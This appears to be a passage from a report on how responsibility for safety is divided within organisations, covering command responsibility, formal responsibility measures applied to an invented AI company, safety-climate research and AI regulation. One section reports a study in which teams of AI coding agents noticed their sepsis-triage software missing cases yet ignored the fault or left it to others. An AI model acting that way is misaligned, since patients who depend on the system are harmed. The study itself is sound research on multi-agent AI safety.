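| Power | Effective control over the troops | Effective control over the subordinates and the activities concerned | Authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation |
| Knowledge | Knew of the crimes, or should have known | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes | None required |
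| Failure | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures | Did not prevent or correct the violation |

Courts applying command responsibility look for actual control, not just rank. In 1998, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Zdravko Mucić as a superior for crimes at the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, because he ran the camp in practice. It convicted his deputy, Hazim Delić, only of crimes he had committed himself, because he lacked real power to prevent or punish the guards' crimes.

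Distance from the troops can also weaken the case against a commander. Troops under the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two, partly because they found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of commanding troops in a foreign country from far away. The decision was controversial because a commander who sends troops abroad chooses to supervise them from a distance.

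John Park was the president of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970, the Food and Drug Administration told him there were rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in late 1971, wrote to Park, and found more evidence of them in March 1972. Park said he had given the job to subordinates he trusted and could not have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him, and the court fined him $50 on each of five counts.

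The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. It held that prosecutors need only show that an officer had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and failed to. Officers can argue in their defence that they were powerless to prevent it. Three justices dissented because the trial judge had not told the jury that it must find Park at least negligent.

The Park rule is too strict as a guide to moral blame, because it could convict an officer who had no reason to suspect a problem. But the verdict on Park is easy to defend. After the Philadelphia letter, he knew that the people he relied on had already allowed the same problem once, and he admitted at trial that the company's system for handling sanitation was not working perfectly. Delegating a task is reasonable until there is evidence that the arrangement is failing, and then a senior person has to do something different.

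The standard for military commanders is closer to the ordinary idea of moral responsibility because it combines power, a duty to know and a failure to act. But it is used only to decide whether a commander is guilty. Judges can consider degrees of responsibility when they choose a sentence.

### Measuring each vote on the committee

Formal measures give degrees of responsibility, at least for votes. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. Someone who was not a cause scores 0.

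If a candidate wins an election by six votes to five, any one supporter could have reversed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch before a sixth could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6.

The invented AI company's committee needs four of its seven votes to approve a release, and all seven were in favour. A member with more than one vote has to cast them all the same way.

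| Member | Votes in favour if only this member switches | Other change needed | Votes in favour after that change | Votes in favour if this member then switches too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (3 votes) | 4 | Head of product switches | 6 | 3 |
| Head of research (2 votes) | 5 | Chief executive switches | 4 | 2 |
| Head of product (1 vote) | 6 | Chief executive switches | 4 | 3 |
| Head of safety (1 vote) | 6 | Chief executive switches | 4 | 3 |

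No member could have stopped the release alone, but each would have been decisive if one other person had changed sides. So k is 1 for every member, including the chief executive despite the extra votes, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2.

The Shapley value gives a different result. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, but it can also measure voting power. If the committee members vote in favour one after another, the decisive member is the one whose votes first bring the total to four. A member's score is the proportion of possible voting orders in which that member is decisive.

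Four people can vote in 24 different orders. The chief executive votes first in six of these, second in six, third in six and last in six.

| Chief executive votes | Total before the chief executive votes | Decisive member | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Whoever votes second | 6 |
| Second | 1 or 2 | Chief executive | 6 |
| Third | 2 or 3 | Chief executive | 6 |
| Last | 4 | Whoever votes third | 6 |

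The chief executive is decisive in 12 of the 24 orders, which gives a score of 1/2. The other three members are decisive in four orders each, so each scores 1/6.

A person can outrank a colleague and still have the same power over a decision. The head of research, for example, has two votes, while the heads of product and safety have one each. But any of the three can complete a majority with the chief executive, and without the chief executive, all three have to agree.

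Baier, Funke and Majumdar use the Shapley value to measure responsibility in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021). They identify which groups of people could have prevented an outcome, then average how much each person adds to such groups. On this committee, preventing a release also takes four votes, because opponents with only three votes would leave four in favour. Each member therefore has the same share of the power to prevent the release as of the power to approve it.

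### Why the measures disagree

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, admits that the simple count of changes is naive and suggests alternatives. One counts the votes, rather than the people, that would have to change. Another counts how many of the possible changes to other people's votes would make a person decisive. The other three members of the committee could have voted in seven other ways, six of which would have made the chief executive decisive. For any other member, only two of the seven possible changes to the others' votes would have done so.

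| Member | Fewest people who must change | Fewest votes that must change | Share of possible changes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Head of research | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/7 | 1/6 |
| Head of product | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/7 | 1/6 |
| Head of safety | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/7 | 1/6 |
| Total | 2 | 1⅓ | 1⁵⁄₇ | 1 |

The version that counts votes makes the head of research more responsible than the head of product. This seems a mistake, since the second vote gives the head of research no more influence over any decision than the head of product has. Halpern also doubts that weighting votes always matches our intuitions. Suppose voters with eight and three votes together defeat a voter with ten. Both were needed, so many people would hold them equally responsible, even though one had more than twice as many votes.

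The other measures give different results because they measure different things. Chockler and Halpern start from the votes people actually cast and measure how close the result came to depending on one of them. The Shapley value measures how much power the rules gave each person, regardless of how they voted. This makes it more useful for identifying who had the most power to stop the release. But the chief executive would still score 1/2 after voting against the release and losing, so it would be absurd to treat that score as a share of the blame.

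### Why responsibility is not a fixed quantity

The Shapley scores add up to 1 because anyone who uses them has decided that they should. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) sets out three requirements for dividing a group's blame among its members:

- The members' shares must add up to all of the group's blame.
- Members with interchangeable roles must get equal shares.
- A member whose contribution to every possible subgroup is at least as large as before must not get a smaller share.

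Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. But this is a reason to use it for blame only if a group has a fixed amount of blame, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that talk of "sharing" responsibility is misleading, because it suggests a pie in which each extra person's slice leaves less for the others. In an example from Baier and colleagues that supports his view, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot the same person at the same moment. We would hold both responsible, even if one bullet arrives first. Each assassin did what a lone killer would have done, with the same knowledge and intention, so it is hard to see how the other's presence could make him less responsible.

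Philosophers disagree about how responsible two assassins are when each shoots a victim who could have survived one bullet but not two. Zimmerman thinks each is as responsible as a lone killer, since any shot depends on other conditions, such as a clear line of fire. Others think each assassin only partly caused the death and is somewhat less responsible for it. But even on their view, there is no fixed total of responsibility to divide. If the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident, the first assassin would be as responsible as before, and nobody would be responsible for the rest.

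Chockler and Halpern's scores don't have a fixed total either. In the 6–5 election, the six supporters' scores add up to 6, while in the 11–0 election, the 11 supporters' scores add up to less than 2. The totals can differ because each score describes one person's relation to the result.

Compensation differs from blame because the victim's loss sets the total. If the AI company's directors and managers had to pay for the harm personally, a court would need to divide the full amount among them, and the Shapley value might be a reasonable place to start. But paying a sixth of the compensation would not mean that a manager was only a sixth to blame.

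For the same reason, pressure from the board makes the chief executive less responsible only if it made the release harder to refuse.

### What vote counts leave out

A formal model can show only the causes that someone has included in it. In Halpern's example, a model of a man's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, so it cannot show that smoking was a cause. Similarly, a model that includes only the AI company's four voters cannot show that the engineer or the board was responsible for anything.

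Adding the engineer and the board produces a strange result. Suppose all four committee members would have voted against release if the engineer had warned them directly. That warning alone would have stopped the release, so the engineer scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, twice as much as the chief executive. If the committee would also have refused without the bonus, the board's decision to offer it scores 1 as well.

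The board's score seems reasonable, but the engineer's does not, because the engineer reported the anomaly to a manager, had no vote, and may have had no safe way to reach the committee. Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude people's intentions and the alternatives open to them from the score, and say that moral questions need both.

Degree of blame is a separate measure that takes account of what people knew. It is a person's expected degree of responsibility, given how likely they think each possibility is. Suppose the head of product thought there was a 20% chance that the model would cause harm, and expected everyone else to vote for release, which would give the head of product a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for any harm. The head of product's degree of blame is then 0.2 × 1/2, or 1/10. If a careful person in that post would have put the chance at 60%, the degree of blame based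 on what the head of product should have believed is 0.6 × 1/2, or 3/10.

Halpern gives the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects, which the doctor did not know about. Based on what the doctor actually believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the side effects and checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the degree of blame high. Halpern does not choose between these two approaches. The second is better for judging people in authority, because under the first an executive could reduce their degree of blame by asking fewer questions.

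Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame works less well for people who act together. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Ludwig, who blames every member of a firing squad for joining in the killing, would presumably put it much higher. The low figure fits someone who unknowingly takes a small risk better than someone who wants the prisoner dead.

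### How people assign blame by rank

In 1993, Hamilton and Sanders surveyed random samples of 602 people in and around Washington, 597 in Moscow and 600 in Tokyo to test how the public judges responsibility for wrongdoing at work. Each person heard four stories and rated the wrongdoer's responsibility in each from 0 to 100. The researchers varied whether the wrongdoer was a subordinate or a mid-level manager, and whether the wrongdoer acted alone, went along with colleagues or followed instructions from above.

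In one story that resembles the AI company's case, either an engineer or the head of the design team at a car company does not test adequately because time is short, and a defect later injures several people.

| City and role | Acted alone | Went along with colleagues | Followed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, engineer | 70.2 | 53.0 | 44.5 |
| Washington, head engineer | 69.8 | 70.3 | 58.9 |
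| Moscow, engineer | 77.3 | 53.4 | 45.1 |
| Moscow, head engineer | 81.8 | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| Tokyo, engineer | 74.0 | 54.1 | 36.6 |
| Tokyo, head engineer | 75.4 | 68.3 | 57.5 |

Rank made little difference when the wrongdoer acted alone. It mattered much more under pressure, because people readily excused an engineer who followed instructions or went along with others, but were less willing to excuse the head of the team. Two of the other stories showed a broadly similar pattern. The exception was a story about a newspaper that suppressed news of pollution. People in all three cities held an editor more responsible than a reporter even when the editor acted alone, and instructions from above made less difference. Hamilton and Sanders suggest this is because people expect journalists to use their own judgement.

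The survey cannot fully separate rank from freedom of action. Subordinates in the stories received specific orders, while managers received general policies that left them more choice. In the versions about going along with colleagues, the manager was sometimes head of the committee and could have led it to a different decision. Hamilton and Sanders defend the design as realistic, since high rank and freedom of action usually go together at work. Respondents may therefore have been judging the manager's freedom rather than the title, as Thompson's view would recommend.

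*Distributing Responsibility for Wrongdoing Inside Corporate Hierarchies* reports that respondents in the same surveys held a company more or less responsible depending on how responsible they thought the people inside it were. The wrongdoer's rank and state of mind did not separately affect their view of the company.

Rank can also attract blame for less justifiable reasons. Gibson and Schroeder (2003), in *Who Ought to Be Blamed?*, found that leaders got more blame for failures than people in other positions, but no more credit for successes. If people cared only about power, leaders should get more of both. One explanation is that preventing failure is part of a leader's job, so a leader who does it is only meeting a duty. Another is that people like to blame the boss. The finding alone does not establish which explanation is right.

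In five studies, Bauman, Tost and Ong (2016) found that people wanted to punish a low-ranking wrongdoer less if someone of higher rank in the same organisation had already done the same thing. The effect disappeared when the senior person worked somewhere else or had done something noticeably different. This leniency seems sensible, since a junior employee can reasonably take a superior's conduct as a sign of what the organisation permits. But a superior's example is a weak excuse for doing anything plainly dangerous.

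In laboratory games by Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, a group whose members had different numbers of votes decided how to divide money, and the people who received an unfair share could punish individual members. They mainly punished the member who had proposed the division and the one with the most votes. There was only weak evidence that they punished members in proportion to their votes or singled out members who had a veto. So people in these games seem to have used simple rules rather than anything like the Shapley value.

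People pay some attention to how close a vote was when they judge a voter's responsibility. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, asked people about 170 voting situations. They held a voter more responsible the closer that voter was to being decisive, as Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts. They also held voters more responsible for unexpected votes, such as a vote against the voter's own party. The measure does not account for this effect. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, explain such judgements partly by the vote's causal role and partly by what it suggests about the voter's character.

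People may also blame whoever carries out a decision. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) suggests this is because those people directly cause the result and know what they are trying to achieve, even if they do not know why. A senior person who only gives instructions is further from the harm, which may partly offset the effect of rank.

None of this shows that any of these judgements is correct. In *Why the boss always gets the blame* (2018), a report on research at Ruhr University Bochum, the researcher Newen complains that philosophers have ignored how social roles affect people's moral judgements. The complaint is fair for theories meant to describe ordinary thinking. In a theory of how we ought to judge people, we can instead ask whether the habits found in this research are justified. Refusing to excuse senior people who merely go along with others is justified,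 but blaming whoever has the most votes is justified only when those votes bring real power.

### Who bears the most responsibility for the AI company's release?

The chief executive probably bears the most responsibility, partly because of the three votes but mostly because of what the chief executive could do outside the committee. No other manager had as much power to restore the missing three weeks of testing or give engineers direct access to top management. The chief executive may not have known about the anomaly, but should have known that a shortened test and a bonus for speed made an overlooked fault more likely.

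The board had no votes, so a calculation of voting power would exclude it, but its responsibility is close to the chief executive's because it set the bonus and could have changed it at any time. Directors usually know less about daily work than a chief executive does, which lowers their share of responsibility somewhat, unless they avoided asking about it.

The head of safety and the head of product had equal voting power, but the head of safety is more responsible because judging whether a week of testing was enough was central to that job. The head of research had a second vote, but this does not make them more blameworthy than the head of product. They might be more blameworthy if they better understood what a week of testing could miss.

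The line manager's share could range from almost nothing to nearly as much as the chief executive's. A manager who understood the warning and suppressed it knew what the committee did not and could easily have told them. Low rank would be a poor excuse, because sending a message takes very little authority. The engineer's share is the smallest, because the engineer knew about the problem but had much less power, and used some of that power.

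## Whether leaders shape safety culture and whether naming one person changes conduct

It is fair to blame a chief executive for a poor safety culture only if chief executives can do something about it. Naming a responsible officer is worthwhile only if it changes how people behave. These are separate empirical questions, because leaders might strongly shape a culture without any formal duty to do so, and giving them one might not change how they lead. Researchers have studied leadership and safety in hundreds of workplaces, but they have rarely tested what happens when an organisation names one person as responsible.

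### How closely leadership goes with safety climate

Most of these studies measure safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much priority safety gets. Climate is easier to measure than culture because researchers can use a questionnaire to ask staff whether their supervisor often talks about safety, while culture also includes habits that people may not notice they have.

He, Wang and Payne (2019), in *How is safety climate formed?*, combined 136 studies. In 36 samples with 12,350 employees, the correlation between leadership and an employee's perception of safety climate was 0.48, after correcting for imprecise questionnaires. This is substantial on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Leadership statistically accounts for about 23% of the variation in perceived climate (0.48 squared). Across whole work groups rather than individuals, the correlation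 was 0.45, though from only five samples.

| What the researchers compared with safety climate | Corrected correlation | Samples | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the relationship with one's supervisor | 0.73 | 7 | 5,731 |
| Quality of relationships within the team | 0.68 | 14 | 7,669 |
| Transactional leadership (rewarding good conduct and correcting bad) | 0.67 | 6 | 2,792 |
| Co-workers' attitudes to safety | 0.55 | 4 | 1,941 |
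| Leadership of all kinds | 0.48 | 36 | 12,350 |
| Transformational leadership (inspiring people to change) | 0.44 | 22 | 7,471 |
| Support from co-workers | 0.34 | 5 | 13,568 |

Leaders are one influence among several. He and colleagues compared six features of a workplace and found that the organisation's general climate accounted for 41% of what the six explained together, leadership for 21% and co-workers for 11%. People at the top also affect the general climate, so 21% may understate their influence. But He and colleagues treat leadership as a characteristic of supervisors, so their figures are better evidence about line managers than about chief executives.

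The largest review, *A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety* (Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues, 2022), covers 194 samples and 104,364 people. It found that task-oriented leadership contributed most to safety overall, followed by relationship-oriented leadership. Change-oriented leadership, which includes transformational leadership, was not the largest contributor to any of the seven safety measures, although researchers have studied it most. *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (Haskayne School of Business, 2022) suggests this is because task-oriented leaders are clearer about what they want. It adds that passive leaders, who do nothing until a mistake occurs, tended to have worse safety climates and more injuries. Someone who answers for safety culture would therefore probably do more good by checking that tests run for their full length than by giving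 speeches about values.

These correlations probably overstate leaders' influence. In a typical study the same employees rate their leader and the climate at the same time, and someone who likes the boss may rate both highly. The questions also overlap, since a climate question about whether a supervisor talks about safety is partly a question about leadership. Lyubykh and colleagues found signs of this problem, and signs that studies with weak results are less likely to be published. The studies that He and colleagues reviewed showed little such publication bias, but most of them measured everything at once and so cannot establish that the leadership came first.

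He and his colleagues also estimate that the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.83, depending on the workplace. It averaged 0.54 in health care and 0.39 elsewhere. With this much variation, an average may not apply to a company that builds AI models.

### From climate to injuries

A good climate matters mainly if it prevents harm. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) found that better leadership went with fewer accidents or injuries, but the correlation was only −0.16, in seven samples with 1,585 people. Leadership was more closely related to safe behaviour, at 0.31, as one would expect if injuries depend partly on luck.

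Safety climate correlated more strongly with injuries at the group level than at the individual level. The correlation between one employee's view of the climate and that employee's injuries was −0.14, while the correlation between a group's shared view and the group's injuries was −0.39. Because injuries are rare, one person's record contains very little information, and a group's contains more.

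Most of the data on individuals came from employees' own reports. At the group level, the correlation was stronger when researchers used medical and official records (−0.42) than when they used employees' reports (−0.21). The −0.21 figure comes from only two samples, but the −0.42 correlation is hard to attribute solely to how people fill in questionnaires.

It is still unclear whether a poor safety climate causes injuries or results from them. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards.

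| What came first | What came later | Corrected correlation | Samples | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate | Injuries | −0.24 | 11 | 448 |
| Injuries | Safety climate | −0.29 | 10 | 251 |
| Perceived management commitment to safety | Injuries | −0.30 | 10 | 431 |

Injuries predicted later safety climate slightly better than safety climate predicted later injuries. People who see a colleague get hurt seem to conclude that the company takes safety less seriously than they had thought. If a survey taken after an accident shows a poor safety climate, the accident may have helped create it, and investigators who blame the chief executive for that climate could be mistaking an effect of the accident for a cause.

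The last row is the best evidence that leaders matter. Of the aspects of safety climate that Beus and colleagues examined, management's perceived commitment to safety predicted later injuries most dependably. This still does not prove that commitment prevents injuries, since a company with modern equipment may have both committed managers and fewer hazards.

Unreported injuries make the true size of the effect harder to estimate. Beus and colleagues cite an American audit suggesting that employees may fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly for fear of discipline. This fear is probably most common where the safety climate is bad, so the worst workplaces may look safer than they are, and the real relationship may be stronger than the measured one.

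A more recent study of American firefighters, *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, had 17,627 participants from 275 departments in its first survey. Each extra point on a scale of management commitment was associated with 2% lower odds of reporting an injury in the past year, and each extra point for supervisors' support with 5% lower odds. These differences add up, so a department that scores many points higher would have noticeably lower odds.

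### When companies try to improve the climate

Experiments are better than surveys at showing what leaders can change. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies found in searches that ended in July 2015. Attempts to improve the safety climate, for instance by training leaders to communicate better about safety, had modest short-term effects. There was limited evidence that more intensive counselling had a strong effect that lasted somewhat longer.

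Engineering changes worked better, especially when they protected workers without anyone having to decide to use them. A guard that stops a saw when a hand comes near works whatever the workers' attitudes to safety. Measures aimed at a whole group or organisation also worked better than those aimed at individuals' behaviour.

Leaders can therefore influence the climate deliberately, but changing it may not be the best use of their power. In the invented AI company, the equivalent of a saw guard would be software that blocks a model's release until the full four weeks of testing are complete. A chief executive who had it installed might prevent more harm than one who spent a year improving attitudes. Somebody still has to decide to install the guard and stop people from removing it, and that depends on how much priority leaders give safety.

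None of these studies measured harm from AI models. Most counted falls, cuts and similar injuries, usually to the people doing the work. Employees at an AI company may be less careful when the people at risk are strangers. The findings about behaviour, such as whether staff follow procedures, probably apply to AI companies better than the injury figures do.

### One bystander or five

The best-known evidence that people do less when others could act comes from John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. They then heard a recording of what sounded like one of the other speakers having an epileptic seizure and asking for help. The researchers varied how many other people each student thought were listening.

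| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Students | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who did nothing were often visibly upset, so they do not seem to have been indifferent. They apparently could not decide whether it was up to them to act.

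The groups were small, but later work has mostly confirmed the effect. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined experiments with more than 7,700 participants in total and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. But when Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, they found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

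These findings are compatible. If each of five bystanders independently has a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, which is almost the same as the 85% for a student who believed they were the only bystander. Diffusion of responsibility makes each person less likely to act, but a larger group can make up for it.

Organisations cannot count on this. Colleagues do not decide independently, because the same bonus or intimidating manager can silence them all. Many safety tasks also need sustained work. One phone call is enough to summon an ambulance, but looking after a testing programme takes months, and five people who each do a little of it may leave large parts undone.

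Two other experiments tested the effect of naming someone more directly. Thomas Moriarty (1975) staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach. When the radio's owner had only exchanged a few words with someone nearby, about 20% of those people tried to stop the thief. When the owner had asked them to watch the radio, 95% did. Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1988) told some students at random that they were the leader of their group and others that they were followers. When another member seemed to be choking, the leaders were much more likely to help.

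So giving one person a task can have a very large effect when the task is short and clear and the person has agreed to it. Moriarty's result is less informative about a post that lasts for years. The neighbour had to watch one radio for a few minutes and risked an argument with a stranger, whereas an officer for safety culture has to notice slow changes and may have to oppose the people who decide on promotions.

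### Passing on a decision or sharing it

Naming someone can also give everyone else a person to blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) studied this with groups of four. One player could divide money equally or unequally, or hand the choice to a second player. An unequal division gave these two players nine points each and the others one point each, and the others could pay to punish them. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unequal division, most of the punishment fell on the second. First players also delegated more often when punishment was possible.

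A chief executive could use a head of safety in the same way, by leaving an awkward decision to someone whose incentives make the answer predictable. In real companies, unlike in the experiment, staff and regulators can find out who set the incentives. But the result still supports rules that hold people responsible for tasks they delegate.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020) offered participants money to let a mouse be killed. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. More people agreed to the killing in the groups, and a main reason was their beliefs about whether their own choice would make a difference. The same pattern appeared when the decision was about a charity, and it became stronger when people repeated the experiment.

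Similarly, no single member of the invented company's committee could have stopped the release by voting against it. The experiment suggests that such a committee will approve things that some of its members would have refused alone. One remedy is to let any member block a release, so that everyone knows their refusal would stop it. But the players in the experiment chose privately and at the same time, while committee members can argue, and one persuasive objection may change several votes.

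### What the UK rules seem to have changed

The UK's rules for senior bankers are the largest real attempt to change conduct by naming people. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, around 95% of the firms surveyed said the rules were having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because firms have little reason to tell their regulator that an expensive set of rules has had no effect, and the evaluation had no comparable group of banks without the rules.

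Fines under the regime have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank managed an important supplier properly. TSB's move to a new computer system had locked many customers out of their accounts, and regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million. Neither man was fined for neglecting a duty to look after culture, although Staley's conduct could easily have discouraged other staff from speaking up.

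The number of fines, whether high or low, doesn't show whether the rules work. A low number, for example, could mean that managers now behave better, or that it is hard for a regulator to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

The regime covered banks from 2016, insurers from late 2018 and most other financial firms from late 2019, so researchers could compare how conduct changed in each group as the rules arrived. They would need a measure of conduct that the reporting requirements did not affect, because firms that must report misconduct will record more of it even if their staff behave no worse.

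### A safety lead among AI agents

The most detailed test of naming one person used AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks on their own. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders. All the agents ran on models from Anthropic, an AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research.

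In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In the exercise, any case the software missed was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose how far to favour safety.

Teams usually favoured it less than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the two least capable. The coders each worked on their own module and often never tried out the whole program. When they noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, they were more likely than a lone agent to ignore the problem or treat it as somebody else's.

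The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average results across the models. The last column shows the share of each gain that the researchers could attribute to agents testing the whole program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% |
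| Group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead worked mainly by getting somebody to look at the whole program. The written specification hardly affected whether anyone did so, and seems instead to have made each coder more cautious. Only the combination of lead and specification was reliable with all five models. The lead alone gave uneven results with two of them.

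Two of the changes that failed closely resemble what organisations usually do. One gave every coder personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system and instructions to fix any problem, wherever it came from. This resembles the nuclear standards' requirement that everyone foster a safety culture, and it did not close the gap. All the coders had permission to fix things, so permission alone cannot explain why a single lead did better. The other change required coders to report safety concerns to the project manager. It probably failed because an agent that never tests the whole program has little to report. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

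Results on other tasks were less clear. When teams built a program to recommend news articles, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. The lead and specification together nearly closed the gap for all but one model. In a third test, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. With one older model, adding an ethics lead with authority over the team and a position outside the chain of command raised the proposals' ethical ratings above those of proposals written by a single agent. This arrangement resembles the independent overseer Thompson recommends.

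This evidence applies directly to companies that use teams of AI agents, at least those built on Anthropic's models. For human organisations, it is only a reason to run a similar test. The agents had no bonuses or careers to protect and no fear of the project manager. They also tend to follow a job description closely, so a lead told to check the whole system would do so. A human lead with the same instructions might be too busy, or might give up after being overruled twice. But people can notice that nobody is checking something and take it on without being told, which the agents rarely did.

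### Who gets the blame beside an AI

A named person may also be blamed for things they did not control. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not indicate which member had caused the mistake. In some versions both members were human, and in others one was an AI.

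Participants held the human member 7 to about 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI. This difference appeared even when they imagined themselves as the human, although people usually try to avoid blame. The best explanation was that participants thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. Their views about whether AI has a mind did not explain the effect.

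The experiments used imagined cases, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance, which makes chance findings more likely, but the effect appeared in all four experiments. It probably carries over fairly well to how colleagues and the public would judge a real mistake because, like the participants, they would often know little about what happened inside the team.

Nyilasy and colleagues measured only judgements after the event, so their result does not show that people behave better when they expect this blame. Someone who feels responsible for an AI's mistakes may check its work more carefully, or may refuse the job. The result does, however, strengthen Dekker and Leveson's worry about scapegoats. If an AI system had run the safety test in the invented company, the head of safety might get most of the blame for a fault that the system missed, even if they had no practical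 way to check its results.

### Would a named officer have stopped the release?

In one sense the invented company had already named someone, its head of safety, but that person had no power to restore the missing weeks of testing. In the other two cases, the people given a task could carry it out. The successful safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams could change any part of the program, and Moriarty's neighbours only had to shout at a thief.

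An officer with the power to delay a release would probably have questioned the shortened test, but might not have heard about the anomaly if they had waited for the line manager to call. The AI teams suggest that a duty to pass concerns upwards is not enough, and that someone has to go and look for problems.

### The experiment that is missing

No study has yet randomly assigned human organisations to have or not have a named officer for safety culture, but a regulator or a large company could run one. For example, a hospital group whose 80 hospitals already tell all staff to look after safety could divide the hospitals by lottery into four sets of 20.

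| | No extra powers over safety | Extra budget and the power to stop unsafe work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | Current arrangement | The management team shares the powers |
| One person named | The officer has only the title | The officer holds the powers |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of naming someone, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the powers. Most real reforms introduce both together, so nobody can tell which of them worked. The bottom-left set would also test whether a title without power is worse than no title, as critics of token appointments suspect.

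Serious accidents are too rare to be the main outcome, so the researchers could count how often staff skip safety checks. They could also plant harmless faults to see how many warnings reach someone who can act on them. They should also count warnings from people other than the officer, since a fall would confirm the fear that appointing an officer makes everyone else stop caring. The study would have to run for several years, because a new post may get a lot of attention at first and very little later.

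## Who holds these duties in companies that build AI

A named safety officer needs the power to delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have published who decides on a release. But none of the company policies described below puts one person in charge of safety culture, and the main laws on advanced AI leave companies to decide who looks after it.

### What the laws assign

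The European Union's AI Act gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, such as making a biological attack much easier. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework, which is a company policy for identifying and reducing these risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

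The code's safety chapter, which dates from July 2025, divides responsibility into four parts.

| Responsibility | What the holder does | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company manages the risks | A board committee or an independent council |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives whose work creates the risks, such as the heads of research and product |
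| Support and monitoring | Helps the owners and checks their work | An executive who does not run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal auditors or an outside assessor |

Companies can adapt this structure to their size and organisation. At the invented company, the heads of research and product would own the model's risks, and the head of safety could monitor those risks. Keeping the head of safety out of research and product development provides some of the independence that Thompson thinks an overseer should have.

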